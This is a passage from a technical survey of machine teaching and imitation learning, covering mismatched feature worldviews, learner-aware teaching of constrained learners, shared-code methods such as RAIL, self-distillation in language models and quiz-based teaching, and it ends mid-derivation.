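A teacher who knows the learning algorithm can choose features more directly. For each feature on the list, she simulates how the learner would train with it, then adds the one that leads to the highest reward. Haug and colleagues compared this teacher with one who minimises the risk and one who picks features at random. Each of the 100 runs used a new 20 by 20 grid and a new list of 70 random features.

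| How the teacher chooses | What she needs to know about the learner | Learner's performance | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates every candidate | worldview and learning algorithm | highest by a small margin | very long |
| Minimises the teaching risk | worldview, and that it matches features | close behind | short |
| At random | nothing | clearly lower | short |

Knowing the algorithm therefore brought only a small gain. It also required a lot of computation, because the teacher must simulate a full round of training for every feature she has not yet taught. Over the 50 rounds that Haug and colleagues plotted, she simulates 2,275 learners. The other teacher only computes the length of a projection for each candidate.

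The comparison favours simulation because the simulated algorithm was the one the learner used. If the teacher simulates a different feature-matching algorithm, she is taking the shortcut that Haug and colleagues warn against. Suppose that in the corridor she simulates a learner that turns right when its features don't determine which way to go, but the real learner turns left. After the optimal demonstration, the simulated learner earns 6.20 with the middle cell as its only feature, so she sees no need for another. The real learner earns −6.20. She could have seen this danger by computing the teaching risk, which is 1.

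They didn't measure how often a wrong simulation does such harm in the larger grids. In a random grid, the policies that fit a lesson may differ less in reward than the two extremes of the corridor, so a roughly correct simulation might be good enough.

### What the risk-minimising teacher still has to know

The teacher who minimises the risk doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm, but she must know the true weights and the learner's worldview, and be sure that the learner matches features. To apply the stopping rule, she must also be able to measure the learner's true reward.

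Knowing the true weights is the hardest requirement to meet. People teach by demonstration largely because they can't state their weights, as Abbeel and Ng observed about driving. But small errors in the weights cause only small errors in the estimated risk. If the teacher's weights, scaled to length one, are within 0.1 of the true ones, her estimate is off by at most 0.1, because a projection never lengthens a vector. The requirement is also easier to meet in the application Haug and colleagues hope for, in which a system already has an expert's knowledge as a reward function and teaches it to people.

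A mistake about the worldview can be much worse. Suppose the teacher believes the corridor learner perceives cell 5, but the sensor has failed. She expects the optimal demonstration to leave a gap of zero, but the gap may be 12.41. With a human learner, she would have to infer the worldview from behaviour.

*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) includes a simulated teacher who is unsure which features the learner perceives. For $d$ features, the teacher considers $d+1$ possible learners: one that perceives every feature, and $d$ that each miss a different feature. The teacher initially considers the complete learner ten times as probable as each of the others. The number of possible learners stays manageable because the teacher assumes that at most one feature is missing. If any combination could be missing, there would be $2^d$ possible learners, which is 32 for the corridor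 but more than $10^{30}$ for a grid with 100 features.

Experiments with people suggest that it can be worth giving up some accuracy to better match the learner's view of the world. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) gave teacher and student different arrangements of the same items on a grid. The teacher labelled one item from each category, and the student had to work out the rest. When machines taught 480 human students, a teacher who made no errors but whose arrangement matched the student's poorly (0.3 on the paper's scale) did about as well as one who mislabelled 40 per cent of the items but matched the student well (0.8). The students saw every item, only in a different place, so the result concerns distorted worldviews more than missing features.

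The last requirement, that the learner matches features, fails if the learner perceives the features but cannot act on them, for example because it must obey a speed limit that the teacher ignores.

### Worldviews that are not linear

The model assumes that the learner's inputs are weighted sums of the teacher's features. This doesn't describe the car that motivated the model, since no weighted sum of a driver's concepts gives a camera image. Haug and colleagues left nonlinear worldviews to future work. Researchers who train robots have since studied a similar mismatch with neural networks. Their learners are more limited, because they choose actions from their own observations alone and so must act the same way in any two states that look identical to them.

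In this field, the teacher is usually a program that learns a task in simulation with full information, and the learner then imitates it from camera images or other limited inputs. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, penalise the teacher for actions that the learner cannot predict. They start from a known bound on the reward the learner loses,

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\; r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon},$$

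where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step and $\epsilon$ measures how much the two differ in their choice of actions. Like the bound based on the teaching risk, it can be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it allows a loss of 28, although no two policies can differ by more than 20.

One of their tests resembles the corridor. A maze contains a safe path through lava, but the learner cannot tell the path from the lava. An ordinary teacher takes the path, and learners that imitate it fail. The penalised teacher goes around the maze. This route is worse for a teacher that can see the lava, but its learner reached the goal in every test run. In a harder test with a simulated drone, the penalty raised the learner's success rate from 38 to 46 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for plain imitation. All the teachers succeeded more than 98 per cent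 of the time.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, go further by training the teacher to use only information that the learner also has. Two networks translate the teacher's and the learner's observations into a common code, and training makes the codes similar for observations from the same moment and dissimilar for observations from different moments. The teacher learns the task from this code alone, and the learner then runs the same policy on its own version of the code. The table gives the learner's success rates in three of their four tasks.

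| Method | Find the right corner | Cross a grid with a narrow view | Collect objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate a fully informed teacher | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Imitate a penalised teacher | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Share a code with the teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Learn by trial and error, without a teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

In the corner task, only the teacher knows which of four corners is the target. An ordinary teacher walks straight there, and nothing in the learner's observations explains the direction. A teacher without that knowledge has to learn to search, and trying the corners in turn takes at most 28 of the 60 steps allowed. Mammadov and colleagues could identify the target corner from the teacher's code only 25.4 per cent of the time, which is about chance. When they let the reward influence the code directly, private information leaked back in, and the learner's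 success rate fell to 0.28 while the teacher's stayed at 1.00.

In two of the three tasks, the learner did just as well with no teacher, so much of the improvement came from removing the harm that a badly matched teacher does. But learning without a teacher requires rewards, which a car that can't perceive what its driver values may never get. Mammadov and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they need pairs of teacher and learner observations from the same moments. Their designer also controls both networks and gives the learner a finished policy, which is a much stronger position than a teacher has when she must rely on whatever algorithm her learner uses.

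Other researchers also add features to the learner, as Haug and colleagues did, but without choosing from a fixed list. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* describes Feature Expansive Reward Learning, in which a person guides a robot along a few paths from places where a missing feature is strong to places where it is weak. To teach "over the laptop", for instance, the person starts the robot above the laptop and moves it away. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls along each path. The robot gains a nonlinear feature that nobody had to write down, though the person has to know which feature is missing.

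In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the person only has to say what went wrong. If somebody tells the robot not to spill coffee on a laptop, a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) can add a feature for the laptop, widen it to all electronics and remove features that no longer matter. The robot then learns the feature weights from demonstrations, and the reward is still linear in the features. In tests on a small grid, an older method that could only add features scored 1.00, the best possible, when a feature was missing, but only 0.59 when the robot had the right feature defined too narrowly.

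The person in this scheme doesn't need to know the robot's worldview or her own weights, but she does need to see the robot's mistakes, because she reacts to them as they happen. If the robot has no concept of a laptop, it will behave perfectly on every table without one, and she will have no reason to correct it until it carries coffee over a laptop.

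## A learner whose own constraints prevent imitation

A car may perceive every feature its driver cares about and still be unable to drive as she does. In an example from Tschiatschek and colleagues, a driver demonstrates the most fuel-efficient route to an autopilot that prefers highways for safety. Their other examples include a vegetarian who watches a robot roast a chicken and a trainee surgeon who isn't confident enough to copy a difficult procedure. The feature-matching guarantee covers none of these learners. Teaching them new features wouldn't help, because they aren't missing any.

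A learner's *feasible set* contains the feature expectations it can reach under its own constraints. In the simplest version of the model, the learner matches a demonstration whose feature expectations lie in this set, and otherwise matches the nearest point in the set. A *learner-agnostic* teacher ignores the constraints and demonstrates the policy that is best by her own standard, while a *learner-aware* teacher accounts for them when choosing what to demonstrate.

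### Stars and pluses

Tschiatschek and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid on which an agent collects objects. A star is worth 1.0 and a plus 0.9, and each object reappears as soon as the agent collects it, so the best policy is to walk to the nearest star and stay there. But the learner must keep the probability of being within one cell of certain green cells at or below 0.1.

Suppose that every star has a green cell next to it and that the discount factor is so close to 1 that walking time hardly matters. The shares of time spent at stars and at pluses then describe a policy well enough. These shares sum to at most 1, and the learner's share at stars can be at most 0.1.

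| Demonstration (star, plus) | Teacher's own reward | What the learner does | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | (0.1, 0) | 0.10 |
| (0, 1) | 0.90 | (0, 1) | 0.90 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.91 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.91 |

After seeing the optimal demonstration, the learner spends a tenth of its time at a star and the rest in empty cells. It could spend that remaining time collecting pluses, but the teacher never collected any, so each plus would move its behavior further from the demonstration. If the teacher instead demonstrates a slightly worse policy, the learner earns nine times as much reward.

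### What awareness is worth

Let $\Omega_L$ be the feasible set, $w$ the true weights and $\mu^*$ the feature expectations of the teacher's best policy. Whatever the teacher demonstrates, the learner ends up in $\Omega_L$, so its reward can't exceed the maximum of $w\cdot\mu$ over that set. The aware teacher reaches this maximum by demonstrating the best feasible policy, which the learner can match. The agnostic teacher leaves the learner at the feasible point nearest to $\mu^*$, written $\mathrm{Proj}(\mu^*)$. Awareness is therefore worth

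$$\max_{\mu\in\Omega_L} w\cdot\mu \;-\; w\cdot\mathrm{Proj}(\mu^*).$$

This difference can't be negative, because the nearest point is itself feasible. Here it is 0.91 − 0.10 = 0.81. It can be zero even when the learner can't match the best policy. For example, a learner that may spend only half its time at objects of any kind will respond to (1, 0) with (0.5, 0), which is the best it can do.

The aware teacher needs to know the feasible set, but not how the learner measures distance. Suppose the learner measures distance by the largest difference in any one feature. If the teacher demonstrates (1, 0), the learner may choose any point from (0.1, 0) to (0.1, 0.9), because the difference in stars is 0.9 for all of them. If the teacher instead demonstrates (0.1, 0.9), which is feasible, the learner matches it exactly, as it would under any other distance measure. The teacher can find the right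 demonstration with a linear program if the constraints are linear.

Tschiatschek and colleagues assume for simplicity that the teacher can convey exact feature expectations. The average of a finite number of demonstrations will be off by some distance $e$ and may fall outside the feasible set. This does little harm, because the learner still ends up at most $2e$ from the intended point. The intended point is feasible and lies $e$ from the average, so the feasible point nearest the average, which the learner picks, is also at most $e$ from the average.

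A mistake about the feasible set can reduce the learner's reward more, and the size of the loss depends on whether the teacher overestimates or underestimates the limit. If she thinks the limit on stars is 0.2, she demonstrates (0.2, 0.8). A learner that uses ordinary straight-line distance responds with (0.1, 0.8) and earns 0.82, which is 0.09 less than it could have. If she thinks the limit is zero, she demonstrates (0, 1) and the learner loses only 0.01. Underestimating the limit does little harm here because pluses are nearly as good as stars. If a plus were worth 0.2, the learner would lose 0.02 when she overestimated the limit by 0.1 and 0.08 when she underestimated it by 0.1.

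### Preferences that can give way

Many learners have preferences they will give up for a good enough reason. For these, Tschiatschek and colleagues use a learner that maximises

$$H(\pi) \;-\; C_r\cdot\text{mismatch} \;-\; C_c\cdot\text{violation}.$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy is, as in maximum-entropy learning. The mismatch is the difference between the learner's feature expectations and the demonstrated ones. The violation is how far the learner exceeds its preferred limits. $C_r$ and $C_c$ are the weights on the mismatch and the violation, respectively.

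The solution is a policy that looks roughly optimal for an internal reward function. Each reward feature's weight is at most $C_r$ in absolute value, and each disliked feature's penalty is at most $C_c$. With $C_r = 5$ and $C_c = 10$, the penalty for a disliked cell can therefore exceed the highest value that any demonstration could lead the learner to place on a star.

A learner like this may refuse to match a demonstration even when it could, so the teacher needs to know more than what it can reach. She has to solve the learner's whole optimisation problem inside her own, as the driver did with the ridge learner. Tschiatschek and colleagues replace the inner problem with its optimality conditions. The resulting problem isn't convex, so a search can stop at a lesson that isn't the best. They therefore run the search from two starting points and keep the better result.

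They tested this teacher on ten random 10-by-10 grids, each with two stars, two pluses and two dots worth 0.2. They placed green distractors at or next to the stars and yellow ones one or two cells from the pluses. Five learners differed in which distractors they disliked.

| Learner | Dislikes | Agnostic teacher | Aware teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| L2 | green within one cell | 0.01 | 7.20 |
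| L3 | also green two cells away, and standing on yellow | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| L4 | also yellow one cell away | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| L5 | also yellow two cells away | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The agnostic teacher keeps demonstrating stars, so learners that dislike what surrounds the stars learn almost nothing useful. With the aware teacher, L2's result is 90 per cent of L1's, about what one would expect from a learner that collects pluses instead of stars. L5's result is only 1.30 because it is willing to collect little except the dots, so a better lesson could add little.

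The benefit of awareness depends heavily on $C_r$ and $C_c$. Tschiatschek and colleagues report these rewards for L2 at other settings:

| $C_r$ | $C_c$ | Agnostic teacher | Aware teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.17 | 6.90 |
| 10 | 5 | 8.14 | 8.13 |
| 10 | 1 | 8.39 | 8.36 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.15 | 4.49 |

When $C_c$ falls from 10 to 5, the agnostic teacher goes from near-total failure to success. A teacher who knows what the learner dislikes, but not how strongly, can't tell which case she is in. The aware teacher does slightly worse in the middle rows, but the difference is within the margin of error, though an imperfect search could also produce it.

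### Finding the constraints by teaching

A teacher usually doesn't know her learner's constraints. Tschiatschek and colleagues remark that without feedback, she can generally do no better than ignore them. This is too pessimistic for the stars and pluses example, where demonstrating only pluses guarantees 0.9 for any learner free to collect them. But their experiments show that a cautious guess can also go badly wrong.

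The teacher can instead adapt to the learner. In each round, she demonstrates a policy with feature expectations $\mu_T$, observes the learner's response $\mu_L$, and uses it to choose the next demonstration. The learner again has hard constraints. The teacher knows that it responds with the feasible point closest to $\mu_T$ in straight-line distance, but she doesn't know which points are feasible.

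One method, *volume search*, starts with the set of everything that any policy can achieve and cuts away what the learner's responses rule out. If the learner fails to match a demonstration, every feasible point $\mu$ must satisfy

$$(\mu_T-\mu_L)\cdot(\mu-\mu_L)\le 0.$$

Otherwise, the learner could have moved closer to the demonstration by taking a small step from $\mu_L$ towards $\mu$, which would have stayed in the feasible set because that set is convex. The teacher rules out the policies that violate the inequality and demonstrates the best one that remains. When the learner responds to (1, 0) with (0.1, 0), the inequality limits the share of time at stars to 0.1. The teacher then demonstrates (0.1, 0.9), the learner matches it, and the lesson ends after two rounds.

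The teacher stops when the learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of her demonstration. The learner's reward is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best it can achieve. Her remaining set always contains the feasible set, so the policy she demonstrates is at least as good as the best feasible one.

The number of rounds is harder to limit. If $m$ linear inequalities define the feasible set and the reward has $d$ features, Tschiatschek and colleagues give a bound of order $m^d$. They argue that each round eliminates one face of the feasible set, and that there are at most about $m^d$ faces. A sharp corner can take more than one round, but never more than $2d$. For the fifteen features of Abbeel and Ng's highway and twenty inequalities, $m^d$ is about $3\times10^{19}$. The true number of faces is much smaller, at most about a million, because each face corresponds to a different subset of the inequalities.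 But no driver could give a million lessons, so the bound is of little practical help when there are many features.

*Line search* doesn't keep track of the feasible set at all. The teacher takes the learner's current behaviour and demonstrates something slightly better in the direction of the true weights:

$$\mu_T = \mu_L + \alpha w.$$

She looks for the largest step $\alpha$, up to a fixed maximum, for which some policy has these feature expectations. The learner moves to the nearest feasible point, $\mu_L'$. Applying the inequality above to this response, with the old $\mu_L$ as the feasible point, gives

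$$w\cdot(\mu_L'-\mu_L)\;\ge\;\frac{\|\mu_L'-\mu_L\|^2}{\alpha}.$$

So whenever the learner moves, its reward rises. Optimisers know this procedure as projected gradient ascent, and here the learner carries out the projection.

With the stars and pluses, the learner starts at (0.1, 0) after the optimal demonstration. The teacher can take a step of 0.47 by demonstrating about (0.57, 0.43), and the learner responds with (0.1, 0.43). The next two steps can only be 0.25 and 0.13, because the demonstrations have limited time to fill. The learner's reward goes from 0.10 to 0.48, 0.69 and 0.79, and approaches 0.91 without reaching it, whereas volume search reached it in two rounds.

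Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that line search brings the learner within $2\varepsilon$ of its best possible reward in a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{D^2}{\varepsilon\,\alpha_{\min}}\log\frac{D}{\varepsilon},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between the feature expectations of two policies. The number of constraints doesn't appear. But the proof assumes that the teacher can always take a step of at least $\alpha_{\min}$ until the learner is within $\varepsilon$ of its best reward. In the example, the possible steps shrink in proportion to the remaining loss, so $\alpha_{\min}$ has to shrink with $\varepsilon$ and the bound grows faster than it first appears to. The main text also defines the best possible reward over all policies, which a constrained learner may never reach. The proof in the appendix uses the feasible set, as it must.

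The experiments used the same kinds of grid. The learners now had hard limits but tolerated some time near each kind of distractor, so the agnostic teacher did better with L2 than before. A conservative teacher assumed every learner had all of L5's dislikes. The table shows rewards on 10 by 10 grids.

| Teacher | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the constraints | 8.42 | 7.62 | 7.68 |
| Agnostic | 8.42 | 3.94 | 3.11 |
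| Conservative | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Volume search, third round | 8.04 | 7.50 | 6.16 |
| Volume search, end | 8.06 | 6.85 | 5.99 |
| Line search, third round | 8.44 | 6.14 | 6.25 |
| Line search, end | 8.44 | 7.64 | 7.22 |

For L2, both methods came close to the teacher with full knowledge. Volume search did so sooner, but line search got closer. Both fell further short with L3. On 15 by 15 grids, line search finished at 5.83 and volume search at 5.38, while the teacher with full knowledge earned 7.35. The conservative teacher did worst throughout because she avoided the stars and pluses to accommodate dislikes that these learners mostly didn't have.

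Volume search got worse between the third round and the end for L2 and L3. Tschiatschek and colleagues explain that their simulated learner found the nearest point only approximately, so the teacher's cuts were slightly wrong. They had already moved each cut a tenth of the way back towards the demonstration to allow for noise. Volume search can't undo a wrong cut, while line search starts afresh from the learner's latest behaviour.

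Both methods require the teacher to know how the learner responds when it can't match a demonstration, rather than to know the feasible set. Suppose a teacher guesses that the limit on stars is 0.2 and begins with (0.2, 0.8), but the learner judges closeness only by the largest difference in any one feature. It may respond with (0.1, 0.7), which is off by 0.1 in both features and is as close as it can get by that measure. The teacher's cut then rules out every policy that spends more than 80 per cent of its time at objects, so she will never demonstrate (0.1, 0.9), although the learner could have matched it. A teacher who knew the feasible set would not have made this error.

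The methods also require the learner's exact feature expectations after each round. A teacher who sees only a few trips, or only the learner's answers to questions, has much less information.

### Teachers who use only what the learner can know

A learner's limited view can also prevent imitation. A robot, for example, can't imitate a teacher who acts differently in two situations that look the same to the robot. Mammadov and colleagues' condition for perfect imitation is that the teacher's observation gives no information about the teacher's action beyond what the learner's observation already gives. They designed RAIL's shared code to enforce this condition on the teacher.

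The code comes from a matching game. Let $z_i^T$ and $z_i^L$ be the codes of the teacher's and the learner's observations at moment $i$. Training reduces

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_i^T\cdot z_i^L/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_i^T\cdot z_j^L/\tau)}$$

and its mirror image, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the comparison separates good matches from bad ones. The loss is small when the teacher's code at moment $i$ picks out the learner's code from the same moment among many others. In the task where only the teacher knows which corner is the target, that knowledge doesn't help with the match, because nothing in the learner's view depends on the target at the start. Training therefore has no reason to keep it. The agent's coordinates, which both parties observe, do help, and a separate network could read them from the teacher's code with 100 per cent accuracy.

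Two further terms make the code usable. An *alignment* term pulls the two codes for the same moment together, because matching alone only requires them to be closer to each other than to the alternatives. Without it, the learner's success rate in crossing a grid with a narrow view fell from 1.00 to 0.66. A *stability* term penalises changes to the code that alter what the current policy does. Without it, the learner's success rate on the same task was 0.53, and this time the teacher also did poorly (0.55) because the code kept changing while the teacher was learning from it.

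In that grid task, the teacher sees all the neighbouring cells, while the learner sees only the three cells in front of it. A fully informed teacher never has to turn, so her demonstrations don't include the turning and looking that the learner needs to do. A teacher restricted to the shared code has to turn and look before moving, just as the learner does.

Mammadov and colleagues also tried two ways of helping the learner without restricting the teacher. In *DAgger*, the learner acts and the informed teacher labels each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken. This worked fairly well for collecting objects in a room, with a success rate of 0.84, but the rate was only 0.38 in the corner task and 0.15 in the grid task. *COSIL* rewards the learner both for doing the task and for agreeing with the informed teacher. It scored 0.08 in the collecting task, 0.28 in the corner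 task and 0.00 in the grid task. Learners with rewards and no teacher did far better in all three.

In a fourth task, a simulated two-legged robot, the "cheetah", must run as fast as it can. The teacher sees all its joint positions and velocities, but the learner sees only the right half of each camera image. Scores are total rewards.

| Method | Teacher | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 2,187 | −268 |
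| DAgger | 2,187 | −484 |
| COSIL | 2,187 | −308 |
| Teacher penalised for actions the learner can't predict | 963 | 721 |
| RAIL | 2,628 | 2,510 |
| Trial and error, without a teacher | | 1,824 |

Mammadov and colleagues repeated the tests but gave the learners the missing information, which was the teacher's observations in the first three tasks and whole images in the running task. Plain imitation, DAgger, COSIL and the penalised teacher then all reached or approached the teacher's performance, so weak learning algorithms probably don't explain the earlier failures.

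The shared code can also be reused for other tasks. Mammadov and colleagues froze the code and trained only the teacher on a changed task, such as collecting rubber ducks instead of medical kits. The learner could then perform the new task without further training. It succeeded 83 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent when they trained everything from scratch. They tested this only within the same environments, so the result doesn't show that a code learned in one town would work in another.

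*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) also hides private information from the teacher while leaving her reward unchanged. It warns that changing the reward can prevent the teacher from learning the task or lead her to exploit flaws in the new reward. The penalised teacher in the running task, whose reward was changed, scored less than half as much as the unrestricted teacher, and her learner could only be as good as she was.

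### The price of a limit and the price of a failed imitation

In principle, restricting a teacher either worsens her own performance or leaves it unchanged. (The RAIL teacher outscored the informed one in the running task, but Mammadov and colleagues had to train the informed teacher with a much lower learning rate to prevent collapse.) The corner task lets us directly compare the loss from restricting the teacher with the loss from a failed imitation. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and reaching the target adds 1.

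- A fully informed teacher reaches the target in four steps and earns 0.96.
- A teacher who tries the corners in turn needs 4, 12, 20 or 28 steps, depending on the target. She earns 0.84 on average.
- A learner that imitates the informed teacher sees her set off towards each corner equally often, so it picks one at random. After that it continues to the same corner, because only trips to that corner pass through those cells. If the target isn't there, no demonstration shows what to do next. If it stays until its 60 steps run out, it earns −0.60, and its average over all four targets is −0.21.

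The loss is 0.12 from limiting the teacher and 1.17 from imitating the unlimited one. Plain imitation had a measured success rate of 0.24, close to the 0.25 that this account predicts. With the stars and pluses, the corresponding losses are 0.09 and 0.90.

The learner could never have avoided the smaller of these losses, because no policy available to it earns more than the best policy the limited teacher can show. Limiting the teacher reduces the learner's reward only if the limit is stricter than the learner's own. The conservative teacher set a stricter limit than L2's, so L2 earned a reward of 1.68 instead of a possible 7.62.

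The same trade-off has appeared in the training of language models. In *self-distillation*, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher is given extra material, such as a reference solution, and the student learns to produce the teacher's output without it. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters on partial solutions that had gone wrong. The model recovered a correct answer in 77 per cent of cases with the reference solution and 37 per cent without it. With an unrelated reference, the figure was 32 per cent, so the advantage came from the content of the reference solution.

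But the student can't see the reference. Under the usual training objective, it can at best match the teacher's behaviour averaged over all the references the teacher might have seen, much as the learner in the corner task averaged over four targets. The paper predicts that training on cases where the teacher's advantage is large can make the student less certain of what to write.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, concludes that extra material is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see when it is used, and harmful if the student would have to presuppose or memorise it. The review cites an experiment in which such material lowered reasoning models' scores by up to 17 per cent in relative terms.

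*A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) therefore proposes to judge a teacher by the change she produces in the student rather than by how well she does with her extra information. By this definition, a good teacher pushes the student in the direction that would most quickly raise the student's expected reward. She resembles the line-search teacher, who starts from what the learner does now and demonstrates something a little better. The definition applies to a student with a fixed policy, so a teacher who meets it may have to change once the student has learned from her.

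## A learner whose algorithm is hidden but whose answers can be observed

A driver often knows nothing about her car's software, not even which sensors it relies on. But she can ask the car whether it would brake in a given situation, or let it drive and watch. Dasgupta and colleagues measured how much such answers help a teacher by comparing two teachers who know equally little about the learner, only one of whom may ask it questions.

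### Teaching without answers

Suppose a car has three sensors, and each gives a danger reading in six situations.

| Situation | Radar | Camera | Microphone | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | brake |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | brake |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | brake |
| D | −1 | −2 | −3 | don't brake |
| E | −2 | −1 | −3 | don't brake |
| F | −2 | −3 | −1 | don't brake |

The car brakes when one sensor's reading is above some threshold, and the driver doesn't know which sensor it uses. If she knew it was the camera, she could show the car just B and E, whose camera readings are closest to zero on either side. For the radar she would need A and D, and for the microphone C and F.

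Without that knowledge she has to show all six. If she leaves out A, a car that uses the radar can set its threshold at 1.5, fit the other five examples and fail to brake in A. Each of the other situations is likewise needed for one of the sensors. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this for any number of sensors. With 500,000 sensors and a million situations, the driver would have to show all million, although two would be enough for any one car.

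The problem also arises when teacher and learner describe situations identically. To teach that nobody needs extra room, the driver had to show one example of every kind of road user that the car might single out. Suppose a thousand kinds fall into ten groups of a hundred, and the car would only single out a member of one group. If the driver doesn't know which group, she needs a thousand examples instead of a hundred. A teacher who tolerates a small error rate can use fewer examples, but in general she still needs about as many as if she drew them at random.

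### Picking examples from the learner's mistakes

A teacher who can ask questions does much better. She gives each of the $m$ situations a weight of $1/m$ and a randomly drawn trigger value. The car proposes a rule, and she quizzes it on every situation to find its mistakes. She then doubles the weights of the situations it got wrong, repeatedly if necessary, until those weights add up to at least 1. When a situation's weight passes its trigger, she shows the car that situation as an example, which its later rules must fit. The car then proposes another rule, and they continue until the car makes no mistakes.

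Suppose the car above uses its camera, and the driver has drawn triggers of 0.41, 0.25, 0.08, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.60 for A to F. The car may propose any rule, even an unhelpful one, that fits the examples so far.

| Round | Car's rule | Mistakes | Weight of each mistake after doubling | New examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never brake | A, B, C | 1/3 | B, C |
| 2 | always brake | D, E, F | 1/3 | D |
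| 3 | brake if the camera reads above −1.5 | E | 4/3 | E |
| 4 | brake if the camera reads above 0 | none | | |

The driver used four examples where two would have been enough, and she never found out which sensor the car uses.

The number of examples is limited because every wrong rule must make a mistake on at least one member of the smallest teaching set. Otherwise that set would not rule it out. Each doubling therefore doubles the weight of at least one member. A weight starts at $1/m$ and never exceeds 2, so if the smallest teaching set has $t$ members, there can be at most $t\log_2(2m)$ doublings. Each doubling adds at most 1 to the total weight, and the chance that a situation becomes an example is at most proportional to the weight it gains. The expected number of examples is at most

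$$\big(1+t\log_2(2m)\big)\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta},$$

where $N$ is the number of rules the car considers and $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the teacher accepts. She draws the triggers from an exponential distribution with mean $1/\ln(N/\delta)$, which makes it very likely that some example eliminates each wrong rule once the weights of its mistakes reach 1.

With $N = 7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound for the six situations is about 35 examples, which is useless because she could simply show all six. But for a million situations and a million rules, it is about 690, compared with a million for a teacher who gets no answers. She doesn't need to know the rules, only an upper limit on how many there are, and setting that limit too high adds relatively few examples. If she allowed for a million times as many rules, the bound would rise to about 1,280. If her limit is too low, she is more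 likely to meet a wrong rule that none of her examples eliminates. If that rule's mistakes already have enough weight, the procedure adds no examples and the lesson can't continue. She would have to start again with a higher limit.

### The number of questions

The 690 examples could require about 42 rounds of quizzes with a million questions each, so Dasgupta and colleagues recommend the method for teaching machines rather than people. They also show that a teacher can't safely skip any situation. The car might be choosing between the right rule and one that is wrong in a single situation. If the driver hasn't asked about that situation or shown it, she can't tell which rule the car has.

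If the learner can say when it is unsure, the teacher needs only one pass through the situations, in random order, showing only those on which the rules that still fit disagree. For a car learning a threshold over a million situations, the bound for this method is about 765 examples. The actual number is much lower, because the car is unsure only about situations closer to the threshold than any it has already seen on that side. If the threshold is in the middle, there are about 27 of these on average. A program can check whether it is unsure by trying to fit each of the two possible labels. A person usually can't list every rule that still fits, so a human learner's "I'm not sure" carries less information.

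The quiz method was tested by using it to shrink training sets. On 4,000 points arranged in two interlocking moons, a support vector machine needed 19 examples, which the teacher added in five batches. When trained on all the points, the same machine relied on 123 of them to place its boundary. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the teacher chose 4,445 examples, while the machine trained on all the images relied on 32,320. In both cases, teaching stopped once the learner's accuracy was within 0.01 of its accuracy with the full data.

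### Helpful learners and unreachable targets

The car in the example went from never braking to always braking after two examples. *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour* (Cicalese, Filho and colleagues, 2020) proves better bounds for learners that behave less erratically. One type prefers rules close to its current one. Such a car would respond to B and C by lowering its threshold just far enough to brake in both. That is already the right rule, so the lesson would end after two examples instead of four.

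Another type of learner picks at random among the rules that fit, so its mistakes help show how common each error is among the remaining rules. The camera can distinguish seven threshold rules. B is wrong under three of them and E under another three, while A and D are each wrong under two, and C and F are each wrong under one. If the driver can ask the car for several random rules before showing it any examples, she will see it fail most often in B and E, the two examples she needs.

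Cicalese and colleagues also study a learner that cannot represent the target, so the teacher can only aim for the best available approximation. Suppose glare makes the camera read 1.5 in situation E. The car should brake in B, where the reading is 1, but not in E, so no threshold is right for both, and a teacher who shows both leaves the car without any rule.

The car can get five of the six situations right by braking in both B and E or in neither. Each rule makes one mistake, but the driver will surely prefer an unnecessary stop in E to a collision in B. She can teach the safer rule by showing B and D and leaving out E. It is hard for her to know that she should leave E out, because when the car brakes in E, it might just have the wrong threshold, which another example would correct. To find out, she could show both B and E and see whether the car can fit them, but she must be able to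 withdraw one of them afterwards.

### Examining a learner that uses other features

Liu and colleagues study a learner that improves its weights in small steps and describes examples with different features from the teacher's. The learner sees the teacher's example $x$ as $Gx$, but the teacher doesn't know the matrix $G$. She gives the learner exams and uses its answers to work out its weights in terms of her own features. Liu and colleagues call the result a *virtual learner*, a copy that uses her features but gives the same answers as the real learner.

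Suppose the driver wants the car's gap to equal speed plus wetness, so her target weights are (1, 1). The car records the same speed as she does, but its wetness figure is twice hers. She asks what gap it would keep at speed 1 on a dry road, and it answers 3. For speed 1 and wetness 1, it answers 7. The car's weights are therefore (3, 4) in her terms, although its internal weights are (3, 2). In general, she needs one numerical answer per feature to work out the weights in her terms.

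She now knows that the weights are off by (2, 3), and she shows a true example whose inputs are in the same proportion. If $e$ is the error in the weights and $\eta$ the learning rate, the error after this example is

$$e' = \big(I-\eta\,\|x\|^2\,G^\top G\big)\,e.$$

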